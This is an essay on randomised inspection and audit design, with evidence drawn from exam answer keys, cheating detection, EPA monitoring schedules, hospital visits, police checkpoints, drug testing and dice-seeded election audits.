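Testing organisations usually deal with the middle bias by *key balancing*. They move the correct answers around until each position comes up about equally often and the sequence looks random. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, describe the unwritten rules that Israel's national testing institute followed for its university entrance test. In a section of 25 questions with four options each:

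- every position held between four and nine correct answers;
- no position was correct more than three times in a row;
- no position was missing from a stretch of about a dozen questions;
- the key included a few short runs, so that it did not look too regular.

Only about 17% of random keys would satisfy these rules.

The publisher of the SAT, the American college admissions test, did not disclose its policy for positioning correct answers, so Bar-Hillel and Attali inferred it from the keys of ten published tests. In the five-option sections, 16% of correct answers were in the same position as the previous one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Random keys for the ten tests would have contained seven or eight runs of four or more correct answers in the same position, but the real keys contained none. A random key for a ten-question section would leave out at least one of the five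 positions nearly half the time, but none of the ten real keys for such sections did. The publisher's policy apparently built in the same alternation bias that people show in the laboratory.

Candidates can use this. Suppose a ten-question section always uses all five positions, and a candidate is sure of nine answers, none of which is D. The tenth must be D. Bar-Hillel and Attali propose a more general method, the *Underdog strategy*: answer every question you can, count how often you have used each position, and give the rarest one as the answer to everything that is left. They simulated 10,000 candidates at each of nine levels of knowledge. These are some of the results for the verbal part of the SAT:

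| Share of answers known | Guesses that were right | Gain in verbal score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 10 points |
| 50% | 26% | 14 points |
| 70% | 28% | 16 points |
| 90% | 32% | 13 points |

Random guesses would have been right 20% of the time. The SAT then gave one point for a correct answer and deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so a random guess was worth nothing on average. A guess that was right 28% of the time was worth

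0.28 − 0.72/4 = 0.10

of a point. Someone who knew 70% of the answers had about 23 verbal questions left to guess, which brought 2.3 points, or 16 on the SAT's scale of 200 to 800. Candidates who knew more guessed more accurately but had fewer guesses to make.

A gain of 10 to 16 points is small, though Bar-Hillel and Attali note that it was about 50% larger than the estimated effect of coaching on verbal scores. Real candidates would probably gain a little less, because some answers they felt sure of would be wrong and distort their count. The figure also applies to the old test, and *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026) recounts that the SAT has since dropped the deduction. That change alone would not remove the advantage, since being right 28% of the time is still better than 20%.

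There is little sign that candidates used it. Bar-Hillel and Attali found no such advice in test-preparation guides or courses, and the only user they mention is a colleague who remembered guessing this way. Most candidates did not balance their answers by instinct either. In the real Israeli test, the 551 weakest candidates in the sample, who were mostly guessing, switched position on 78% of steps. Chance would give 75%, and the key itself switched on 82%. By contrast, when 141 students had to guess where an answer was, knowing only the position of the previous one, just 12 repeated that position, where chance would give about 35. The researchers suspect that hard questions leave candidates no attention to spare for patterns.

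Some test makers defended balancing answer keys by arguing that a long run of the same letter might make candidates avoid correct answers. To check, Bar-Hillel and Attali rearranged two experimental sections so that the first seven correct answers were all B. The 278 people who took the mathematics version and the 235 who took the English one did not tend to avoid the later Bs.

The Israeli institute switched to random keys in 1999 because of this work. It no longer needs to keep its method secret, much as the Los Angeles police could let reporters write about ARMOR.

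### Copying and random seating

Students who choose their own seats can choose whom to copy from. In 2012 a professor at a leading American university suspected students of doing this in a science exam, which they took in a nearly full room with one supervisor. He brought in two economists, Levitt and Lin, whose paper *Catching Cheating Students* (2015) describes how they looked for the copying.

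Among all possible pairs of students, two random students shared an average of 2.3 wrong answers, while students sitting side by side shared about 1.1 more. Neighbours also shared about 1.2 more correct answers, but that is weaker evidence, because any two students shared about 31 anyway.

To find pairs of students who may have cheated, Levitt and Lin estimated how likely each student was to choose each option, given the student's other results. If two students working independently each have a 10% chance of choosing a certain wrong answer, both will choose it 1% of the time. The sum of these chances over all the wrong answers is the expected number of matches. Neighbouring pairs were 62 times as likely as other pairs to be among the most suspicious 0.1%. Levitt and Lin concluded that more than 10% of the 242 students had probably cheated.

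Friends who sit together may also study together and learn the same mistakes. The researchers tested this at the final exam. Students chose their seats as usual, staff recorded where they sat, and then everyone moved to a randomly assigned seat. Those who had tried to sit together no longer shared an unusual number of wrong answers, so studying together could not explain the earlier pattern. Students who ended up side by side did not share an unusual number of wrong answers either. About four students were still under suspicion because of matching correct answers.

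Random seating may not be the only reason there was less copying in the final. The final also had four supervisors instead of one, and two versions of the paper with the questions in different orders. The professor had also told the class that he would call in experts at catching cheats. Any of these could have discouraged copying. The same problem affects the comparison of school tests in Colombia in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014). Signs of copying were mostly less common where the central government supplied the supervisors, but the schools do not seem to have been assigned at random, and multiple versions of the test may explain some of the difference.

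Detection did not lead to much punishment either. The professor reported twelve students and four confessed, but the dean's office cancelled the hearing under pressure from parents. A university that finds it hard to punish copying has a good reason to prevent it. Stanford, which historically did not allow supervised exams, began a trial of them in 2024. Its Faculty Senate has since voted to permit them (Stanford University, 2026). Stanford's Academic Integrity Working Group's *AIWG Exam Integrity Best Practices* (2025) required assigned seats in the trial, partly to make it harder for students to plan to sit near a partner.

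### How invigilators watch a room

Much less is known about invigilators. Minott (2018), in *External Examination Invigilators' (EEIs) Beliefs and Inference About Activities They Consider Important*, searched four research databases and found no study with data from working invigilators. He then observed five of them over four exam sessions at a London school. Some stood between the desks of students they suspected of copying. This probably stops the copying, but it also shows everyone else where the invigilator's attention is. Minott did not record the invigilators' routes or how often they watched each candidate.

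A larger study has the same gap. Wankhade and Akre (2026), in *Strengthening Academic Integrity*, observed seven sessions of a medical exam in the Indian city of Nagpur, each with 14 invigilators and about 210 candidates. They recorded no cheating but warn that this does not prove there was none. People may also have behaved better because they knew they were being studied.

Official guidance covers what invigilators should be able to see more than how they should move. British rules, as Telford College restates them, require invigilators to be able to see every candidate at all times. But an invigilator who can see every candidate is not necessarily watching them all. Even at Nagpur's generous ratio of one invigilator to 15 candidates, an invigilator who watched one person at a time could watch each for only four seconds a minute.

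Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how predictable invigilators' routes or glances are, and there seems to be no good evidence that candidates time their cheating by them. Some probably do, since they sit in the same room as the invigilator for hours, but how often it happens and whether it works are open questions.

### Reviewing recordings of online exams

In many online exams, software records each candidate and staff, often called proctors, review the video later. Watching all of it is tedious, so Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, built a tool that groups the moments when a candidate looks in similar directions. A proctor can then go directly to the moments when the candidate was looking away from the screen. The system described in Drake University's *Online Proctoring with Webcams* also flags parts of a recording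 for the instructor to review.

These systems look for the worst cases instead of drawing a random sample. A candidate who learns what triggers a flag and cheats without looking away may face no human review. Staff could close this gap by adding some unflagged recordings at random. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 recordings and staff review those plus a random 50 of the other 950, each unflagged candidate has about a 5% chance of review. The random recordings would also give a rough idea of how much cheating the software misses. No published figures seem to show how often institutions review unflagged recordings at random.

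The outcome also depends on the reviewer. Belzak, Lockwood and Attali (2024), in *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments*, found that some remote proctors are consistently stricter than others. Suppose a strict proctor would act on 60% of violations and a lenient one on 20%. If a draw decides who reviews each recording, every cheat faces a 40% risk. If the lenient proctor always handles the evening exams, candidates who find this out can book an evening slot and cut their risk to 20%.

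### What chance can fix in an exam room

With a random key, any strategy based on position gets one answer in four right on average, or one in five with five options. Candidates can still gain marks by luck or by copying a neighbour's letters. *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) therefore recommends shuffling the options separately on each candidate's paper. A copied letter is then no better than a guess, although someone close enough to read the neighbour's paper can still see which answer was chosen and mark the same one.

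Random seating usually separates students who plan to cheat together. In a class of 242, two friends have less than a 1% chance of sitting side by side. But a weak student may still get a strong neighbour by chance. Exceptions can also make the seating less random. The seating program in *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) assigns seats at random after taking students' preferences into account, so two friends who ask for the same small area would improve their chances of sitting together.

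If an invigilator draws her route at random, candidates can't work out where she will be in five minutes, but they can still see where she is now. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) points out that an attacker who can see a guard waits until she is far from the target. Similarly, if the invigilator needs 20 seconds to walk back from the far end of the hall, a candidate who needs five seconds with a hidden note has time to use it, whatever route she has drawn. Putting a second invigilator behind the candidates would probably help more, because they would have to turn round to find out whether anyone was looking. Claremont McKenna College's *Tips for Proctoring Exams* advises staff to watch from the back of the room.

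## Inspections that the inspected can foresee

Some inspectors publish their schedules in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and uses monitors to check whether each county meets the limits. Many of these monitors run only one day in six. At the end of each year, the EPA posts the next year's monitoring dates on its website, where local officials and factory managers can see them.

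The timetable saves money. The EPA estimates that a site costs about $21,000 a year if it runs one day in six and $41,000 if it runs every day, because staff have to collect samples by hand and analyse them in a laboratory. The timetable also gives a good estimate of average pollution, as long as nobody reacts to it, because the monitored day moves through the week and each weekday comes up once every 42 days.

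### Air quality on unmonitored days

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite to measure air pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much particles in the air weaken sunlight. It measures the whole column of air, including air far above the ground, but its readings don't depend on the EPA's calendar.

He studied pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. It was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution hardly differed among the unmonitored days but dipped sharply on the one day in six that was monitored. The dip was about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

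A gap of 1.6% matters mainly to counties close to a limit. One limit at the time was an average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. If the air at ground level followed the satellite's pattern, a county that averaged 14.9 on monitored days would have averaged about 15.1 over all days. The gap was also much larger when a county was in danger of breaking the rules, exceeding 7% after a month when fine particles averaged more than 15 micrograms. It vanished when recent pollution was far below that.

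Few natural or commercial activities follow a six-day cycle, so other explanations are hard to find. Zou tested for them in three ways:

- He looked at sites that ran every day, where nobody could gain by choosing the date, and found no gap.
- He looked at more than 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants. Most of them follow the same calendar, but the pollutants they measure have no legal limit. He found no gap there either.
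- He followed 490 places where a monitor closed. The calendar is national, so he knew which days the monitor would have run. A gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closures.

After the closures, pollution rose on the dates when the monitor would have run and hardly changed on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than simply postponing it until the next day.

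### Who responded to the calendar

The EPA judges whole counties, and it can block almost all highway projects in places that stay above the limits. Local governments therefore have a strong reason to keep readings low. They also see last month's readings, which factories usually don't.

Zou found one way in which local governments may have used the calendar. Many of them issue warnings on high-pollution days, asking people to drive less and save energy, and officials have some discretion over their timing. The 6,232 warnings he studied were about 10% more likely to start on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. He estimates that the calendar influenced only about 100 of them, so warnings are at most a small part of the explanation.

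Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers. These plants run at only about 60% of capacity, so they can slow down for a day and catch up later, whereas coal power stations often run around the clock. This fits the idea that factories contributed to the gaps, but Zou had no record of any factory changing its output because of the calendar.

The obvious remedy is to monitor on random days, but staff need notice to prepare their fieldwork. If the EPA drew a year's random dates in advance, it would also have to give them to local governments, which may be among those gaming the current schedule. More frequent monitoring seems to help even without secrecy. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of a response at some of these sites too.

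Local agencies may also be able to switch off a monitor at a convenient time. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether shutdowns of more than 1,300 monitors coincided with local pollution alerts. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Random dates would not prevent this, because the agency could still act on its own pollution forecast.

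### Hospitals during a surprise visit

The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced for accreditation visits to US hospitals, but once they are in the building, the staff know they are there.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The patients were older and disabled people insured by Medicare at 1,984 hospitals. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during visits had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death in every 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

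The overall estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.22 points. The researchers assigned made-up visit dates to the hospitals 1,000 times to see how easily chance could produce such a fall in mortality. The real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes with made-up dates.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, kept them about as long, and showed no clear change in rates of one common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest or two standard measures of patient safety. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggest that staff may have been more focused under observation, but say this needs further study.

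Deaths fell when the inspectors arrived and returned to their usual level after the visit. Hospitals therefore don't seem to have foreseen the visits, or at least did not improve before them, but the inspectors still saw slightly better care than usual. An unannounced visit stops people from preparing, but if it lasts several days, they can still change their behavior during it. An inspector who wants to know about ordinary weeks has to look at evidence from before she arrived.

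### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

The studies of air monitors and hospitals had no comparison group with a less predictable schedule. The drunk-driving experiment in Rajasthan had one, because some police stations rotated their checkpoints among three roads. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, adds that the fixed checkpoints were always on the same day of the week, so drivers could predict both the place and the day.

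The published figures need some care. The reductions of 17% and 25% quoted earlier for rotating checkpoints come from the abstract of the study by Banerjee and colleagues, but its results section gives these as averages for all the stations that ran checkpoints. The separate results, calculated for the fixed checkpoints from the study's tables, are:

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
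|---|---|---|
| Rotating among three roads | down 35% | down 36% |
| Fixed on one road | down about 8% | down about 22% |

Both figures for fixed checkpoints could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of checkpoint is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths, which were much rarer. J-PAL, citing an earlier version of the study, gives reductions of 29% and 30% for the rotating checkpoints.

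The falling number of drunk drivers caught at fixed checkpoints is better evidence that people learned the schedule. Each extra checkpoint per week reduced the number caught per night by about 0.5, when the average was about 1.3. More frequent checks had no such effect where the checkpoints rotated.

When the campaign ended, the police held one last checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. Compared with areas that had no campaign, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where checkpoints had been fixed on the best road. The number fell in the fixed areas even though the police had never checked the second road there, so drivers had not simply moved to it. Banerjee and colleagues think that a checkpoint on one road made drivers suspect the second as well, but that drivers soon risked the third, where they had never expected many police.

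The rotating checkpoints also covered more roads, so the experiment supports only a modest case against fixed schedules. A predictable checkpoint made drivers more careful even on a road where they had never come across one, but they could still take another road, and accidents did not clearly fall.

### Rules for random drug tests

The US Department of Transportation regulates both whom employers of truck and bus drivers test for drugs and when they test them. Employers must choose names by a scientifically valid method, such as a random number table or a computer, and give every driver an equal chance in each draw. They must not announce the tests in advance, and they must spread them reasonably over the year.

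The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power plants go further. Plants must collect samples at varied times, including weekends, holidays and night shifts. They must also either conceal when collections are happening or make it look as if samples are collected on at least four days a week. Someone who has just taken a test must immediately be eligible for another.

These requirements match habits that people show elsewhere. Someone choosing workers by hand might skip one she tested last week, and a collector would probably rather come during office hours. Drawing names at random does not correct the second habit. Suppose a computer picks the names, but the collector comes only on Tuesday mornings and the test detects a certain drug for three days. A worker could take the drug any time from Tuesday afternoon to Friday evening without risk of testing positive, however often the computer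 picked his name.

The rules show what regulators were worried about, not how employers behave. An auditor could check employers' behavior by comparing the days and hours of past tests with the hours people worked.

### The case for announcing what will be checked

Secrecy can also be a mistake. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares a teacher setting an exam with police trying to stop people from speeding. He argues that the teacher should announce exactly what will be on the exam if the students find learning hard, although more able students learn more when the requirements are vague. Similarly, when catching speeders is expensive, police should announce where they are.

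Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam covers ten. Knowing a topic that comes up is worth 20 units of effort to a student. Learning a topic takes an able student 1 unit and a struggling student 3. If the teacher draws the ten topics at random and keeps them secret, each topic has a 10% chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2 units on average. The able student learns everything and the struggling student learns nothing. If the teacher announces the ten topics, both students learn only those ten.

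She can do better by announcing a longer list and drawing the exam from it at random. With 66 topics on the list, each has about a 15.2% chance of coming up and is worth about 3.03, just enough that the struggling student will learn it.

| What the teacher announces | Topics an able student learns | Topics a struggling student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 |
| The ten topics on the exam | 10 | 10 |
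| A list of 66, from which she will draw ten | 66 | 66 |

In a class where half the students are able, students learn an average of 50 topics if the teacher announces nothing and 66 if she announces the list. Announcing nothing leads to more learning only if more than about two-thirds of the class are able.

An overseer faces the same choice when she has too few checks to reach the deterrence threshold everywhere. If she can check 10% of items but the threshold is 15%, she could announce that she will pick all her checks at random from two-thirds of the items, which gives each of those a 15% chance of being checked. The police in the town did the same when they checked only brown-eyed people.

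But the exam example depends on each topic being a separate decision. A struggling student who has to learn the ten announced topics does not end up knowing less about the other 90. A drunk driver needs only one road home, so if the police announce which of three equally suitable roads they will guard, he can take another and commit the same offence.

The air monitoring schedule is closer to the exam. Pollution fell on the announced days without clearly rising on the others, so the schedule may have made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. But the EPA also uses the readings to judge the whole year, and air on the announced days may not be typical of the rest. Similarly, if a teacher announces ten topics, good results would not show that her class knows the other 90.

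### Announcing a campaign but not its locations

An overseer can announce that checks are coming without saying where. Eeckhout and colleagues define crackdowns partly by the fact that people learn about them before deciding whether to offend. They mention criminologists who see a crackdown as a bluff, a brief show of force that makes people overestimate their risk of being caught. A bluff should lose its effect as people learn the real odds, but extra checks that raise the actual risk don't have this weakness.

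Banerjee and colleagues simulated what would have happened in Rajasthan if the police had publicised their campaign against drunk driving, for example on the radio. In their model, which allows 20 checkpoints in 120 days, the police choose how long the campaign lasts and how many checkpoints to put on each road. The best unannounced campaign reduced drunk driving by 67%, while the best announced one lasted slightly longer and reduced it by 72%. In both, the checkpoints covered all three roads and the exact nights were random.

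They repeated the simulation for drivers who already had an accurate idea of how the police worked. The reduction was then 97% without an announcement and almost 100% with one. These figures depend on assumptions far from conditions in Rajasthan, where drivers had hardly ever seen such a checkpoint. But they illustrate why publicity can help, since it lets drivers learn that the risk has risen before they meet a checkpoint.

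Some US police forces go further and publish the exact place and time of a checkpoint. The model does not justify this when drivers can easily avoid that road. Even in its most favourable case, the best campaigns kept some chance of a checkpoint on every road.

### How regularly an inspector should return

A regulator who inspects the same firms for years has to decide how evenly to space her visits. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm that wants a good reputation and a regulator who pays for each inspection. The firm's effort makes good quality more likely, and quality tends to persist. An inspection reveals the current quality to the public.

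With a fixed timetable, a firm has little reason to make an effort just after an inspection. Suppose the benefit of effort fades by a tenth each month. If inspectors come every January, only 28% of the benefit of an effort made just after one visit remains at the next. If they instead have a one-in-twelve chance of coming each month, they still average one visit a year, but an average of 43% of the benefit remains at the next visit, whenever the firm makes the effort. On a fixed timetable, inspectors would have to come every eight months for that much of the benefit of an effort made just after one visit to remain at the next.

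Random visits are therefore the cheapest way to keep a firm working. The chance of a visit should stay the same however long ago the last one was, because any period when a visit is less likely gives the firm a reason to slacken. But some random visits will come soon after the last one, when the regulator has little new to learn about the firm's condition.

In Varas and colleagues' model, the best policy often combines random and scheduled inspections. After each visit, a firm gets a "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the others in a pool, where the chance of a visit is the same at every moment. If she cares only about the firms' effort, there is no holiday and all visits are random. If firms would mostly do good work anyway and she mainly needs information, she inspects every firm when its holiday ends, so visits follow a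 fixed timetable. Varas and colleagues suggest that random inspections make sense for restaurant hygiene, and regular ones for aircraft safety.

The holiday is compatible with the rule that a nuclear worker must be eligible for another drug test immediately, because poor quality can last longer than the detectable traces of drug use. In the model, a firm that neglects quality during its holiday risks still having poor quality when the inspector returns. A worker with a guaranteed month off from testing could use drugs for most of it and pass the next test.

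Regular inspections can also encourage people to report their own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator who wants a firm both to comply and to admit when it doesn't. While the firm reports that it is complying, it pays no fine but is inspected at regular intervals, and it faces the largest possible fine if an inspection shows that it lied. When it admits a problem, the inspections stop until it reports that it is complying again. In this model, inspections on a fixed timetable achieve as much compliance as any other kind could. The result applies to problems that persist until someone fixes them, because an inspector can still find them later, but not to brief violations such as an hour of extra smoke from a chimney.

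### Choosing between a timetable and a surprise

Taken together, the theory and the field evidence suggest four questions for an overseer who is deciding whether to reveal her schedule.

| Question | Reason to announce | Reason to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Are there enough checks to deter people if she spreads them evenly? | No | Yes |
| Can people move a violation to another place or time? | No | Yes |
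| Will the evidence still be there when she comes? | Yes | No |
| What does she need most? | Information about current conditions | Constant effort between visits |

A regulator may have too few inspectors to deter every firm when firms can easily move their violations. If the regulator announces a smaller target, firms will avoid it, but if the target stays secret, the risk of inspection is too low to deter them. The regulator would need more inspections or a heavier penalty.

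The third question depends on how much notice people get. Notice undermines an inspection if it gives people time to remove the evidence or briefly improve their behaviour. A restaurant can clean a dirty kitchen in a day, so even a day's warning may ruin the inspection. If replacing faulty wiring takes three weeks, a week's warning does little harm, and it lets the owner make sure someone is there to open the doors. Varas and colleagues make a similar point about teaching, that surprise quizzes suit material students could cram at short notice, while scheduled exams suit material that takes long study.

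Outside evaluators of AI companies would face the same decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes reviews inside companies that develop the most capable models, and warns that a predictable schedule could give a company time to select documents or influence how its staff behave. It considers reviews at the company's discretion, at regular intervals, after important changes in risk, or unannounced at random times. It suggests combining them, for example by using regular reviews as a baseline and others to respond to changes. Reviews after important changes would depend on the company to tell the evaluators that a change had happened.

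The proposal notes that unannounced visits are already normal in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. It does not test how well they would work in an AI company. During a visit lasting weeks, staff could still be more careful than usual, as hospital staff may have been. Logs from the weeks before the visit would show more about ordinary practice, if the company could not edit them.

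## Public dice and lotteries that decide what is audited

An overseer who draws her sample in private may be unable to prove that she chose it at random. If the same factory comes up three years running, its owner may suspect that she picked it deliberately, and the list of chosen factories looks the same whether she rolled dice or acted on a grudge. US election officials deal with this problem by rolling dice in public.

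In November 2026 Texas began its first *risk-limiting audit*, in which people examine randomly chosen paper ballots to test whether the reported winner really won. Officials started it by rolling 20 ten-sided dice (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). Sixteen states use such audits. The same month, state employees in Georgia rolled 20 dice to start audits in 20 counties (WSB-TV, 2026, *Georgia election 2026*).

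The dice are one part of a *committed randomness device*. The overseer first fixes the list of items and the rule for turning a number into a selection, in a way that would expose any later change. She then draws the number in front of witnesses. Anyone with the list, the rule and the number can repeat the selection and check whether they get the same items.

In the Texas audit, dice chose the ballots and people then read them. One activist objected that "a dice roll is not an audit," but without random selection the sample would be weak evidence of who won. The reported winner of the Senate race led by 12 percentage points. If the two candidates had really tied, a random sample of 600 of their ballots would show him ahead by that much only about 0.2% of the time. If officials had picked the 600 ballots by hand, nobody could calculate such a figure, because the officials might have chosen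 ballots from counties that favoured him. Another critic wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible. A ballot audit cannot do this, however its sample is chosen, because an ineligible voter's ballot looks like any other.

### From rolling for items to rolling for a seed

Early proposals used dice to pick the items directly. *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006), by Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill, explains how to choose precincts, the local voting districts, with ten-sided dice. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a simplified version. If a state has 5,000 precincts, officials roll four dice, one for each digit, so a roll of 4, 0, 5 and 2 picks precinct 4,052. They roll again if the number is too high or has already come up.

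Observers can follow the dice method without any mathematics. The election researcher Joseph Hall wrote that several places in California planned to use it, while others relied on selection software from vendors, which is very hard to verify. Cordero found that some officials feared the association between dice and gambling.

Rolling dice directly is slow when the sample is large or when each item needs its own chance of selection. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, considers rolling six dice for each of 5,000 precincts. This would take 30,000 rolls, or more than 83 hours at ten seconds a roll.

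It is also vulnerable to a single bad die. Calandrino and colleagues imagine a cheat who can stop one die from landing on anything below five, perhaps with glue. Even if he doesn't know which digit that die will supply, he can safely commit fraud in any precinct whose number contains only digits below five, which is about 625 of the 5,000 precincts.

Both papers therefore recommend a *seed*, a starting number from which a computer or calculator derives the whole selection. Officials roll only enough dice to produce the seed, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic that follows.

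### A small case

The usual tool for the arithmetic is a *hash function*, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but even a slight change to the text gives a number that looks unrelated. In Rivest's example, 15 dice rolls produce the seed 279016755606125. He joins the seed to the precinct number 023951 and applies the hash function MD5. The result, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is 0.6989.

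Officials audit a precinct if its fraction is no higher than the audit rate. At a rate of 5%, they would not audit precinct 23,951. The fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one precinct in twenty will have a fraction of 0.05 or less. Officials can also set a higher rate for larger precincts.

Working out a hash by hand is impractical, so Rivest designed a substitute for a cheap pocket calculator. It splits the six-digit item number into three pairs and the seed into three groups of five digits, and puts one pair in front of each group. It then adds the square roots of the three resulting numbers and keeps only what follows the decimal point. With the same seed, item 10 gives

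√0027901 + √0067556 + √1006125 ≈ 1430.0091,

so its fraction is 0.0091. These are the fractions for ten batches of ballots:

| Batch | Fraction | Audited at a 10% rate? | Audited at a 25% rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7196 | No | No |
| 2 | 0.9612 | No | No |
| 3 | 0.2369 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.2307 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3759 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.4916 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.2637 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.7959 | No | No |
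| 9 | 0.8573 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.0091 | Yes | Yes |

Before the dice are rolled, the clerk responsible for batch 10 cannot know that auditors will check it. After the roll, he can work this out in about a minute with a calculator.

The substitute is weaker than a hash. If the last die had shown 6 instead of 5, the fraction for batch 10 would have changed only to 0.0096, so someone who knew the first 14 digits would already know almost the whole selection. Rivest says he intends his function for public seeds and warns against using it where the seed must stay secret.

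The seed also has to be long. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) shows that small seeds give an attacker an advantage. If officials rolled two ten-sided dice to choose 10% of 5,000 batches, there would be 100 possible samples, and an attacker could work them all out before the election. About 40 of the batches would appear in three or fewer of those samples, and the attacker could confine the fraud to them. With 20 dice there are 10²⁰ possible seeds, too many to list.

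### Colorado's procedure

Colorado has run these audits since 2017. Its procedure is set out in the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024).

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | The secretary of state publishes the *risk limit*, the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. For most statewide contests it is 5% or less. |
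| By the Friday after it | The secretary chooses which contests to audit. |
| By 2 p.m. on day 10 | Each county sends in its list of ballots and the machine's record of the votes on each one, together with a hash of each file. |
| Day 13 | People at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The secretary publishes the seed at once and the list of chosen ballots by midnight. |
| Afterwards | Two people from different parties fetch each chosen ballot, or watch staff fetch it. The secretary compares the votes on it with the machine's record. |

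In the 2026 primary, according to Yellow Scene (2026), counties counted until 10 July and the state drew the seed on 13 July.

The hashes act as fingerprints of the files, so if a county changed one vote in its records after the draw, the file would no longer match its hash. Without the hashes, a dishonest county wouldn't need to foresee the sample, because it could wait for the draw and then correct the records of the chosen ballots. Publishing them makes the county commit to its record of every ballot before it knows which ones people will check.

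To guard against missing ballots, counties must compile the list independently of the voting system and confirm that its ballot count matches the machine's records.

The secretary picks the contests by judgement, considering how close they were and whether there is any cause for concern, so the dice decide only which ballots to examine. Counties must send their hashes to the secretary's office, but the rule does not require the office to publish them before the dice roll. A voter who distrusts the office would have more reason for confidence if she had a copy of them beforehand.

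The audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a malfunctioning voting system, according to the Colorado Secretary of State (2025). Accurate machines would produce this result, but it does not show how well the audits would catch a bad count. The evidence for that is the mathematics of the sample.

### Who rolls the dice

Under Colorado's rule, the Secretary of State chooses members of the public at random to roll the die, though staff may roll it if nobody comes. At one meeting, the secretary drew twenty attendees' names from a hat, and each of them rolled one digit. But the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2024) describes a meeting with an online link where the plan was always for staff to roll the dice. Viewers can see the numbers on video but can't pick up the dice.

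Rolling the digits one after another makes the sample easier to rig. Suppose ten of 100 batches contain fraud and officials will check ten. A fair draw misses all the bad batches about 33% of the time. Once 19 digits are known, only ten samples are still possible, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of them misses every bad batch. Someone who could control the last die would only need to work out which digit to roll. He would have to do that between two rolls and cheat in front of an audience, so the danger is small, but rolling all the dice at once would remove most of it.

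Calandrino and colleagues propose a method that works even if most participants are dishonest. Party officials, candidates and citizens each roll five dice ten times at home, write down the 50 digits and seal them in an envelope. Once all the envelopes are in a transparent locked box, officials open them and enter every digit into a computer, which combines them into one seed.

One honest participant is enough to make the seed random. Suppose three people each write down a digit and seal it in an envelope, and the seed is the last digit of the total. Two of them conspire and write 3 and 8. If the third picks a digit by rolling a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, the total is equally likely to end in any digit, so the conspirators gain nothing. The envelopes are needed because a person who saw the other two digits before writing his own could choose the result.

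This is more robust than public dice but harder to explain. Cordero had already found that he had to choose simpler methods over technically better ones because of how the public would see them. The states that now roll 20 dice and use a published algorithm have compromised. Their draws are quick and easy to check, although observers still have to trust the dice.

### Two separate guarantees

A public draw shows that the overseer did not choose the sample, but it does not by itself stop the other party from adapting to that sample. If the EPA drew its air monitoring dates on television, factories would still know them in advance.

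To keep people from adapting to a check, the selection has to stay unknown until they can no longer change what they did. An auditor who picks invoices by hand after the books have closed meets this condition unless the company has learned her habits, but she can't show that she chose fairly.

Fixing the items before the draw gives both guarantees. When the dice are rolled, the ballots are already in sealed containers and the counties have handed in their records, so no one can exploit the seed. Calandrino and colleagues give the same reason why officials can publish the seed immediately.

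| Procedure | Does it prove the overseer didn't choose? | Can the other party adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Close the records, then pick by hand | No | Only by learning her habits |
| Draw in public, then let people act | Yes | Yes |
| Close the records, then draw in public | Yes | No |

### Brazil's audit lottery

The first guarantee is especially valuable when a government checks politicians. If a president's officials choose which mayors to investigate, any mayor from another party can call the investigation a vendetta. Brazil has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money.

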